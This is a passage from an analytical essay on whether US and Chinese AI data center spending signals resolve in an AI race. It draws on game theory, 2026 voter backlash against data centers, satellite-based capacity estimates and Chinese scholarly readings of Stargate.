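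The two motives may converge later, because guaranteed orders help Huawei improve its chips, which could let China race without depending on American suppliers. A rival could learn more from whether Beijing lets its leading private developers buy foreign chips. If it did so while barring state projects from buying them, China would be pursuing both insurance and the race. If Beijing forced its best developers onto slower chips as well, it would be accepting a delay at the frontier.

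The plan's other features suggest mixed aims. A network that connects existing sites across many provinces resembles regional policy, and an analyst quoted by Prior said the main beneficiary would be the economy as a whole. China Mobile's gigawatt-scale parks are large enough for frontier training, but a telecom company might use them mostly for inference. Records of how much of the capacity goes to training runs, and for whom, would be better evidence of the plan's purpose than its budget is.

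State programs elsewhere look more like insurance than racing:

- **United States.** The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support domestic chip manufacturing, largely because American companies depended on factories in Taiwan. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to scrap it, but later that year he used its money for the Intel stake. The goal of making chips at home outlasted a change of president, although the terms did not.
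- **European Union.** In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which included a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories," data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The entire fund is worth less than a sixth of Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico. It may prevent dependence on American cloud companies, but it's too small to convince anyone that Europe will match them.
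- **Japan.** Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, aims to mass-produce advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027. The Japanese government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen by the spring of 2025, at a time when Rapidus had no record of mass production and few private investors. That is a real sacrifice, but Japan is making it to regain a place in chip manufacturing and reduce its dependence on Taiwan. A chip factory does not train models.
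- **The Gulf.** In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, within a planned campus of five gigawatts. Emirati money pays for much of it, but the chips are American and need export licenses from Washington. The Emirates can show that they want a place in the industry, and perhaps a source of income after oil. They can't credibly promise to race, because another government controls the chips.

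### Would voters punish a leader for stopping?

A promise to win the race ties a president's hands only if voters would punish a retreat. In the game of chicken from the first section, if B races, A gets 2 from slowing down and 0 from racing. If voters would penalize A by more than 2 for slowing down, A would race whatever B did.

Voters might instead punish a leader for racing. A gets 4 if it races while B slows down, and 3 if both slow down. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down better for A whatever B did. If B knew that, it would race, because it would get 4 instead of 3. An unpopular buildout could therefore encourage a rival to race even while the data centers were being built.

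By 2026 American voters had turned against data centers, at least near their homes. In a May Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community (cited in Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). In July, New York became the first state to freeze large data centers, for one year. Trump demanded an immediate reversal, and Governor Kathy Hochul refused within hours (Stan, *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'*, 2026). *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI advocates feared other Democrats would follow.

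The most direct evidence comes from local ballots in November. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that voters in parts of 13 states voted directly on data centers and opposed them almost everywhere. All ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on charter changes backed by Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to restrict the largest data centers, approved them. These votes isolate opinion on data centers better than any race between candidates, but places where residents organize a ballot measure probably have more opponents than average.

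Elections between candidates are harder to interpret. Newsweek counts 13 "AI boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, and concludes that boosters were the most likely to lose. Its numbers don't show that, because if most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would be boosters even if voters had ignored AI. A fair test would compare the losers with Republicans who won in similar districts. An Associated Press report carried in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* says that data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters.

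Politicians' behavior is better evidence, because they can lose their jobs if they misjudge voters. Republican candidates in at least five states adopted tougher rhetoric or proposed restrictions before the election, The Jerusalem Post reports. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one after pressure from his Republican opponent, and won the governorship. KSL reports that of the 34 winners in the governor's races the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

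In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that the Republican Senate campaign committee had privately warned AI companies that support for data centers could weaken nationwide if Jon Husted lost his Senate seat in Ohio. His opponent, Sherrod Brown, had called him "the face of data centers." Husted lost, so other Republicans now have a prominent example of the political risk of being associated with data centers.

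### Opposition to a building and opposition to the race

Most of this anger was about electricity bills, water and tax breaks. A president could respond by moving sites to federal land or making companies pay for their own power, while continuing to race. Trump has tried the second approach through a voluntary pledge that technology companies would pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. By late July, 23 Republican governors and no Democratic governors had joined it, according to SAN's *Data centers could define the midterms*. If such measures satisfied voters, a president would lose support for careless construction but not for racing.

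The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, goes further. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would slow AI development, with an immediate national halt until safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains and that data centers don't raise utility prices or damage the environment. By March, more than 100 communities had enacted their own moratoriums. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, would ban building new data centers and expanding existing ones, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

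Such a ban would limit future capacity, but developers could still train models at existing sites. It would also apply only in the United States. To restrain other countries, the sponsors would ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to those without comparable safeguards. China is already replacing American chips with its own, so the export ban would probably restrain it less than it would restrain countries without a chip industry.

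The sponsors also point to support from the industry. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would back a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and in February Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed an attempt to slow down on a similar condition. These statements are cheap talk, since the condition may never be met. But they fit the companies' financial incentives, because each would lose much more revenue by pausing alone than by pausing jointly.

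Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and most winning candidates who favor stronger regulation have not endorsed a national halt. To a rival, the bill mainly shows that American politicians can now openly support slowing down.

Nobody knows how voters would treat a president who stopped the buildout. Their treatment of the governors who support moratoriums is a poor guide, because a state can refuse data centers and still benefit from a national lead that other states maintain. Under a national halt, no other states would be maintaining that lead. If Chinese developers then overtook American ones, voters who had opposed a site in their own town might still blame the president for losing the lead. A halt would also hurt retirement savings invested in AI companies, and voters might punish the president for that sooner than for any loss of national standing.

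For now, a president seems more likely to lose votes by continuing the buildout than by restricting it. That weakens the claim that American leaders have tied their hands, but it makes their support for data centers stronger evidence of resolve, because an unresolved president would find it easier to keep quiet. Trump kept backing data centers after public opinion had turned against them, and in August he wrote that communities could refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor."

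Trump's persistence may be better evidence of resolve than the $500 billion of other people's money he announced in 2025. But the Constitution bars him from a third elected term, so candidates such as Husted bore much of the political damage. He may also have misjudged the public mood, or cared more about donors and the stock market than about China. At most, his persistence shows one president's resolve, and his successor may have other aims.

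It is also unclear how far a president can overrule the states. Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the administration already has the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly. If Trump tried, he would risk political support for an unpopular cause, and a rival would learn that he was resolved. If the courts then stopped him, the rival would also learn that his resolve was not enough to override the states.

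### Less opposition in China

Beijing faces much less open resistance. China Money Network calls public opposition to data centers "notably absent," and CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* describes few obstacles for Chinese AI firms. Some residents may object but stay silent, because protest is risky and newspapers are not free to report it. Silent opposition, however, does little to slow construction.

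Xi Jinping has no election to lose over a data center, which gives a rival reason to expect China to keep building. But it also means he gives up little by approving a site, while an American president who supports an unpopular one risks losing votes. A rival could therefore think China more likely to race and still learn less about resolve from each new Chinese site than from an unpopular American one.

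The same freedom makes it easier for Beijing to stop. Voters can't punish Xi for a retreat, and state newspapers could present one as prudence, as they might have done with the cutbacks of 2025. He would still face local officials who had borrowed to build, state companies that had placed orders, and perhaps nationalists who had heard for years that China would lead. These groups could make a retreat uncomfortable, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they could hurt him, so the threat they pose does little to convince a rival of his resolve.

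### The race as an argument for permits and subsidies

Companies that build AI data centers benefit when officials believe that slowing down would hand the lead to China, because they get faster permits, cheaper loans and fewer restrictions. They would gain from making this argument whether or not it was true, so the argument is cheap talk about national resolve.

The Climate and Community Institute calls the urgency of winning the race "ginned-up" and connects it to tax breaks and public subsidies. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos portraying China as a technological threat. Some industry allies blame Chinese propaganda for part of the opposition to data centers, a claim experts told Capelouto was far-fetched. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations,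 warned that treating every issue as a matter of national security against China would make the label meaningless.

A self-serving argument can still be right. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China's ambitions deserve a response, including help with data centers. He also recommended export controls, which cost American chip companies sales, so his advice doesn't simply match what the industry wants. But Chan thinks the country that best spreads AI through its economy will win, and that may not be the one with the most powerful models. On that view, Washington could support data centers for years without developing more powerful models as fast as possible.

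Supporters' arguments to local audiences suggest that they don't expect the race with China to persuade many voters. Trump considers data centers critical to beating China, but PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* reports that he recommended them to mayors and governors for the jobs and taxes. After the election, the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, also warned of lost tax revenue. In Kansas, the Republican candidate for governor, Ty Masterson, invoked the race, but the Washington Examiner's *As data centers sprout across the US* quotes him promising in the same campaign that data centers would be built on Kansas's terms or not at all.

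A subsidy won with this argument may still be evidence of resolve, but only if the company would not have invested without it. Every company asking for help has reason to say it needs the subsidy, so neither the government nor its rival can easily tell which subsidies changed a company's decision.

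## What rivals can see and how they have read it

A foreign government can watch the building sites, read permits and company accounts, and estimate how many chips manufacturers sell, though it can't sit in on the meetings where companies and officials decide what to build. Private researchers do the same with commercial satellite pictures, and they publish their methods and some of their mistakes. A large state also has its own satellites and spies, so it can probably see at least as much.

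### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch AI, a research organization, runs a public tracker of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how its analysts use photographs to estimate the number of chips in a data center. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans and estimate how much heat they can remove. Because almost all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, the analysts can then estimate roughly how much electricity the computers can use. Finally, they work out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time and how many of them that much power could run.

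At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Estimates for other sites agree less closely. For Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

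Epoch AI expects its estimates of power demand from computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, so an estimate of 170 megawatts means roughly 121 to 238 megawatts. Larger errors can occur. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling model doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

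The tracker also misses many sites. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It had covered about 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If the interval is right, the sites outside the tracker could hold from about a quarter to more than twice as much compute as the sites in it.

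The missing compute isn't entirely hidden, because Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. Sales figures thus give a rival a fairly good idea of how much compute exists worldwide, and photographs show where some of it is. To estimate how much belongs to a particular country, the rival has to guess the rest.

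Public documents add information about planned data centers. American data centers usually need air quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Grid operators and utilities announce large new customers. Companies tell investors about their capital spending and future commitments, though rarely site by site. These records make the United States unusually easy to watch. Publication rules vary by country, and without permits an outsider knows little about a site before construction begins. Washington therefore probably knows less about planned Chinese sites than Beijing can learn about planned American ones from public records.

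Documents can also mislead. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, compared official claims with satellite images at two sites. In April 2025 Khazna, a large Middle Eastern data center builder, announced that the steel structures at its site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but its opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

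The second site was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. A rival that relied on Khazna's press release and xAI's permits would have overestimated what Khazna had built and underestimated what xAI had.

### Cost, use and intent

A rival trying to judge resolve most needs to know what a data center cost its builder, which satellites cannot photograph. Epoch AI publishes a cost for each site, but calculates it from the site's power demand. Its model assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power demand, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, whichever chips the site holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion.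 That cost is almost exactly 0.17 times $38 billion, so it adds no information to the power estimate.

The real cost may well be lower. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* notes that Chinese data centers generally cost less than American ones, because labor, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. Even if rivals knew the exact figure, they would not know how much of the money the builder expected to earn back.

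A photograph also can't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI points out that companies may use the same data centers to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers. Electricity use might hint at it, since thousands of chips training a single model tend to work and pause together, which makes the site's demand swing. But a rival would need access to the meter, and operators can smooth out the swings with batteries. The analysts often don't know which company uses a site, because AI developers rent space from cloud companies under secret contracts.

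Intent is even harder to observe. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement. Satellite pictures could show Beijing that work had stopped, but not whether Microsoft was changing the design, waiting for equipment or losing interest in the race.

### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis dealt with this problem in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), from which Spence later borrowed the terms "signal" and "index." For Jervis, a signal is a statement or act, such as a diplomatic note or a promise, whose meaning depends on an understanding between the two sides. A dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is something the observer believes is hard to fake because it is tied to the other state's real abilities or intentions. Most of Jervis's signals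 are therefore cheap talk, while a costly signal is closer to what he called an index.

An index depends on what the observer believes, and a state that knows what its rival is watching can exploit that. As the story is usually told, the Soviet air force flew the same few long-range bombers past foreign guests more than once at a Moscow air show in 1955, and the Americans counted some of them twice and raised their estimates of the bomber fleet.

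The evidence about data centers runs from almost pure signal to almost pure index:

| Evidence | How hard it is to stage | What it tells a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Very easy | What the builder wants others to believe |
| Permit | Easy, since it obliges nobody to build | A plan, which may be out of date |
| Company accounts | Risky, since false figures are illegal | How much the company has spent in total |
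| Cleared land and foundations | Fairly cheap | Somebody has started paying |
| Finished building with cooling and power | Expensive, even without chips | There is room for a certain number of chips |
| Running capacity | Very hard | Roughly how much compute the owner has |

By Epoch AI's figures, an empty data center would cost about a third as much as a full one, and it might look much the same in an ordinary photograph. Thermal images could reveal the difference, because a working site gives off heat. An owner who had paid for the building and its power supply would rarely leave it empty to fool a foreign government, but China's idle sites show that capacity can go unused for other reasons.

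The table also shows why better observation may not settle the question of resolve. Evidence further down the table is harder to fake, but it increasingly shows ability rather than resolve. A running data center is an excellent index of how fast its owner could race but, like most physical objects, a poor index of how much its government would bear to keep racing.

### Public doubts about Stargate's money

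When Trump announced Stargate in January 2025, most of it was at the top of the table, and Americans quickly questioned it. Musk wrote within hours that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Asked about the dispute, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, would vouch only for his own company's $80 billion. Trump said he hoped the backers had the money but didn't know, and that the government was contributing none. Within days the Financial Times reported that Stargate had not yet secured the funding it needed. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the venture had not completed a single data center deal in six months and had cut its goal for the year to one small site.

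Chinese officials could read all of this. Musk was competing with OpenAI and suing it, so he had reasons to belittle the project, but the two newspapers did not share those reasons. In early 2025, a rival would have had good reason to consider the $500 billion a bluff.

The construction still deserved to be taken seriously, because builders had begun work at Abilene in 2024, months before Stargate was announced at the White House, and satellites had recorded the land clearing. The announcement combined this real site with a much larger sum of uncommitted money, so it could look like a serious program or a bluff depending on which of the two an observer considered. Loans, leases and finished buildings have since made it much harder to call the plan a bluff, at least for the sites that have lenders and tenants.

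### Chinese readings of the American buildout

Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang work at a policy institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that advises the central government. Their article on Stargate, *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li and Yang, 2025), appeared in April 2025, less than three months after the project was announced. They conclude that Stargate highlights American strategic planning and resolve to compete. They see it as a serious challenge to China and expect tighter technology restrictions, tougher competition in foreign markets and a fight over skilled researchers. They recommend that Beijing spend a larger share of its budget on basic AI research, attract private money and make breakthroughs in core technologies. They list stable financial support among the project's typical features and don't mention the doubts about Stargate's funding.

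Much of what Li and Yang describe was never part of Stargate. They write that the project gives companies multi-year government contracts and raises AI to the same priority as defense projects, but the announcement contained neither. Both closely match a November 2024 proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission wanted Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI, with multi-year contracting authority and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. Li and Yang seem to have merged that proposal, which Congress had not adopted, with a private investment plan. They also write that Stargate would limit foreign investors' seats on the boards of important companies, although two of its four initial funders were foreign.

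This mistake makes the signal look much stronger than it was. A program with defense priority and government contracts would be attributable to the state and would be evidence that Washington itself was willing to pay. Stargate as announced was a group of companies promising to invest. If officials in Beijing made the same mistake, they would have concluded that Washington was more resolved than the announcement could show, and American negotiators would not have known they had sent that message.

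A milder version of the error appears in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In one essay, Lu Chuanying, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, describes a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure as having used Stargate as its main instrument. Joe Biden signed the order of that name a week before Trump presented Stargate. Lu is wrong about the connection but right that both presidents wanted more data centers, so a rival may get details wrong and still be right about the general direction.

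Lu's main argument is that the two countries are taking different paths to AGI. In the United States, a few large companies concentrate money and compute on making the most capable model, and Stargate supplies the computing base. Lu thinks this could produce quick breakthroughs but may lock the country into one technical approach, with little room to adjust if it stalls. China, in Lu's account, treats AI as general infrastructure and spreads it across the economy through computing networks and practical uses. Lu considers this path more stable, but harder to coordinate and possibly slower to produce breakthroughs.

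Lu sees lock-in as a weakness of the American approach, while Schelling would have seen it as a source of bargaining power. Both views can be right, but a Chinese official who shares Lu's might respond to American lock-in by waiting for the approach to fail, and so see no reason to slow down.

The previous autumn, Lu and Cai Yue, a doctoral student at Tongji, had written about American policy in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025). They list Stargate among the strategic priorities of Trump's second term but devote far more space to American restrictions on China. They argue that Washington's aim has changed from staying ahead to making the gap permanent, citing a growing list of sanctioned organizations, controls on chips and cloud computing, and limits on visas. Because some of these measures cost American companies sales, a rival has reason to take them more seriously than data centers, which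 companies would build anyway.

Lu and Cai also doubt that the huge American investment will pay off. They think the technology is immature and the return very uncertain, and they argue that this uncertainty is one reason the Trump administration has loosened regulation. They point to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to leading Western ones with, by their account, a twentieth of the computing effort of GPT-4. Observers who believe that good models need so little computing will be less impressed by a very large data center. Lu and Cai also discount American rhetoric, observing that the administration's loud statements against regulation have not turned directly into policy, since the White House budget office kept some rules on managing risk.

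Other contributors to the CISS collection see a threat. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes about military AI, where each side experiences the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater effort. He warns that the two countries could lose their security even if they win the race. Qi believes that each side is also trying to change the balance in its favor, so he does not consider this a classic security dilemma, in which both want only to be safe. Lu and Cai give a more traditional account of military AI, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive systems for preparations to attack. Neither discussion is about commercial data centers, but a rival that can't tell what the chips inside them are for may well see them as a threat too.

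Cai Cuihong, who teaches American studies at Fudan University and helps run its center on AI governance, gave the clearest judgment of American resolve in an August 2026 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). She said the American debate "is therefore not about whether to compete, but about how to compete." Her evidence is mostly political. She says three administrations have treated China as the main competitor in AI, and that government departments and companies share that premise even when they disagree about the means. She cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, but she uses it to describe how American innovation works rather than to show resolve, and she cautions that it leaves out Chinese public spending.

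Cai Cuihong thinks residents who protest data centers object to the local burdens and may still support AI development, so she does not read the protests as a sign that Americans want to slow down. That was a reasonable interpretation in August, three months before data centers did so badly in the midterms. If Beijing believes that voters dislike only the buildings, it will see less sacrifice in a president's support for the race, and a president who expected to impress Beijing by accepting the political damage of supporting data centers might be disappointed.

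### American readings of China's plans

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China's planned data center network "underscores Beijing's resolve to drive cutting-edge technologies," even as debt was starting to squeeze other spending. That pressure is a good reason to see the network as a costly signal, because a government that protects one program while cutting others reveals more about its priorities than one that spends freely on everything.

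But the same article reported that the plan was still in early discussion and was partly meant to spread AI through public services such as health care, transport and city management. Adding work on the power grid could take the total from 2 trillion yuan to at least 5 trillion, or roughly $740 billion. An American official who wanted to alarm Congress could quote the larger figure, although most of it would not be for data centers.

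Trivium China, a firm that analyzes Chinese policy, notes in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years in January 2025, when three government agencies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure. The firm also calls the sum "peanuts" next to American spending. If the two Chinese figures describe the same program, Beijing had settled on the amount by the month of the Stargate announcement, so the later surge in American spending can't have caused it, and anyone who read the plan as a new escalation was mistaken.

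At least one intelligence agency described it that way in public. *China Intensifying the AI Race with the USA* (2026), which the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine published 13 days after Bloomberg's report, gives the same figures and says that China is "sharply ramping up" its efforts. The agency may know more than it published, but the example shows how easily observers can treat a draft reported in the press as evidence of a rival's determination.

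American analysts often judge China by its chips instead of its budgets. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Huawei site in Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

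A small site could mean that China is unwilling to race or unable to. China's shortage of chips suggests that it is unable to, which would make modest spending poor evidence of weak resolve. But by June 2026 Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Bloomberg reported that shipments had not begun and interpreted the delay as a sign of growing confidence in Chinese hardware. According to the CFR study, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If Beijing was turning down chips it could have had, inability does not fully explain its modest spending.

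Some Americans saw earlier Chinese cutbacks as evidence of a mistake. When MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many data centers stood idle, Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, blamed inexperienced companies and local governments that had followed a trend and built the wrong kind of facility. On that view, neither the construction nor the cutbacks revealed much about what Beijing was willing to bear.

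China also has motives for building data centers that have little to do with the United States. Its inland provinces produce more wind and solar power than they can easily use, and Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, asks whether data centers could absorb it. A wind and solar plant pictured in the article is part of a project to supply the Horinger cluster. An American analyst who counted every new building there as a move in the race could be wrong about some of them, which may have been built to use surplus electricity.

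### Is Beijing racing for AGI at all?

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China commission who later became a senior State Department official, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project depended on that belief. But in August 2025 the technology analyst Selina Xu and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and once the chair of a national commission on AI and security, argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley had become fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use.

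Chinese sources give some support to Schmidt and Xu. Lu writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly adopt the concept of AGI. Lu and Cai quote Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to emphasize self-reliance and practical application. But the official summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Lu also expects China's path to lead to AGI eventually, through widespread use of AI.

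These statements are cheap talk too. A state racing for AGI would gain by persuading its rival that it was only improving factories, because the rival would then feel less pressure to hurry. The physical evidence doesn't settle the matter either, since a national network of data centers could serve factories this year and train a frontier model the next. But if Schmidt and Xu are right, American analysts who treat Chinese data centers as proof of resolve to race are wrong about which contest China is in, and the data centers show Beijing's determination to pursue a different goal.

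### Resolve, threat, bluff and mistake

The table sorts the main readings. Some authors appear more than once because their readings overlap.

| Reading | Of the American buildout | Of the Chinese buildout |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve: they will keep going | Li and Yang; Cai Cuihong | Bloomberg |
| Threat: it endangers us | Li and Yang | Helberg, before the 2026 plan |
| Bluff: there is less money than they say | Musk | Trivium China, in part, since it doubts the news and the scale but not the money |
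| Mistake: they are wasting money or backing the wrong approach | Lu, who sees it as a risk | Goodrich, on the idle sites |

Because Li and Yang believe that the United States is determined, they want China to spend more, which shows how closely resolve and threat can be connected. They received the signal, perhaps more strongly than anyone intended, but did not recommend restraint. A reader who saw the investment as a bluff or a mistake would have less reason to hurry but no reason to yield, because he could wait for the money to run out.

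The readings also draw on different evidence. Authors who see resolve point to politics, such as the agreement between American parties or Beijing's protection of one program from cuts, while those who see weakness look at money and technology. Few in either group use the physical measurements that Epoch AI makes possible, and those who do tend to draw conclusions about capacity.

### What published articles reveal about leaders

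None of this proves what Xi Jinping or Donald Trump believes. Leaders have secret intelligence, which may contradict what scholars read in the press. In the Cuban missile crisis, the report about American hospitals reached Khrushchev through military intelligence, so a historian who had only Soviet journals would not have known about it.

It is hard to tell from a title page how close a writer is to government. The science ministry commissioned the project behind Li and Yang's article, but that project was about China's system of science planning, not Stargate. CISS also takes commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. These connections show that officials consider the institutes useful, but not that a minister read a particular essay or agreed with it.

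Alarmed readings are also likely to be overrepresented, because few people who thought Stargate posed no challenge would submit an article about its challenges. Experts in science policy have a professional reason to recommend more money for science, just as American supporters of export controls have a reason to emphasize how much China needs foreign chips. Chinese scholars who think their leaders are wrong about AI can't always say so in print, so scholars whose articles agree with official policy may just be repeating it.

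Some articles are meant to be read abroad. The CISS collection appeared a month after Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, and CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. People writing in that setting have a reason to stress shared risks and to present China's aims as calmer. In Jervis's terms, their essays are partly signals, and American readers should be careful about treating them as indices of what Beijing thinks.

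The errors in these articles may be more informative than the opinions. Li and Yang probably made an honest mistake when they described government contracts for Stargate, since they had no obvious reason to invent them. They are specialists who had weeks to study a public announcement made in an open country. If they could confuse a private venture with a state program, so could an official with an hour to prepare a briefing. American officials who have to interpret a draft Chinese plan through unnamed sources are in an even worse position.

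## What rivals do in response: yield, build faster or obstruct

Suppose a rival government correctly concludes from a country's data centers that the country will race. If the two states were playing chicken, the rival would slow down, because it would fear a mutual race more than any other outcome. But their payoffs may be different, in which case the same signal either makes no difference or leaves both states worse off.

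### When proof of resolve doesn't help

In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other state does, each state does better by racing, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A slows down, B gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from slowing down. If A races, B gets 1 from racing and 0 from slowing down. B does one point better by racing in both cases, so its estimate of *p*, the chance that A will race, doesn't affect its choice. If A spent $500 billion on data centers and raised that estimate from 0.2 to 1, B would still race. Proof that A would slow down wouldn't change B's choice either. Only something that changed the payoffs, such as an agreement with penalties for cheating, could make B slow down.

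In an assurance game, each state would rather slow down if the other does, and races only for fear of being left behind.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, slowing down gives B an average of 4 − 4*p* and racing gives it 3 − 2*p*, so B slows down only if *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.2, B expects 3.2 from slowing down and 2.6 from racing, so it slows down. If A builds enough to push *p* to 0.8, B expects 0.8 from slowing down and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Each state would have received 4 if both had slowed down, but after A's successful signal both race and each receives 1. In chicken, the same rise in *p* would have made B yield.

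In both tables, B gets 0 from slowing down alone and 1 from a mutual race, so neither game is chicken. A government that expects the loser of an AI race to lose its independence would rank the two outcomes this way and would have no reason to yield to a resolved rival.

A may not know whether B has the payoffs of chicken or those of the assurance game. Suppose A has the assurance payoffs and believes there is a chance *q* that B has the chicken payoffs. B starts with *p* at 0.2. If A holds back without building, a chicken-playing B races and A gets 0, while an assurance-playing B also holds back and A gets 4. A's expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*). If A builds, convinces B and races, a chicken-playing B yields and A gets 3, while an assurance-playing B races and A gets 1. A's expected payoff is then 1 + 2*q*, so building is better only if *q* is above one half. With these numbers, a state that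 would be content with mutual restraint should try to prove its resolve only if it thinks its rival is more likely to be an opportunist than a frightened state like itself.

### Deterrence and the spiral

Jervis described the two sides of that choice in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, trouble starts when an aggressive state doubts that its opponent will stand firm, as Hitler did after Munich, and the remedy is to remove that doubt. The spiral model describes two frightened states that each arm for protection and see the other's weapons as a threat, which is how many people have understood the years before 1914. In that situation firmness makes things worse, and the remedy is reassurance.

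The spiral grows out of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis added that leaders who know their own intentions are harmless assume the other side knows it too. When the other side arms anyway, they conclude that it must have hostile plans, since they believe it has nothing to fear. In a 1978 article, he argued that the dilemma is worst where attack is easier than defense and offensive weapons can't be told apart from defensive ones. Data centers meet the second condition because a chip that runs a hospital's software can also help design a cyberattack.

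The deterrence and spiral models are hard to test against each other during a race. If B responds to A's buildout with its own, proponents of the deterrence model will say A's signal was too weak, while proponents of the spiral model will say it was too strong.

### A fleet fixed by law

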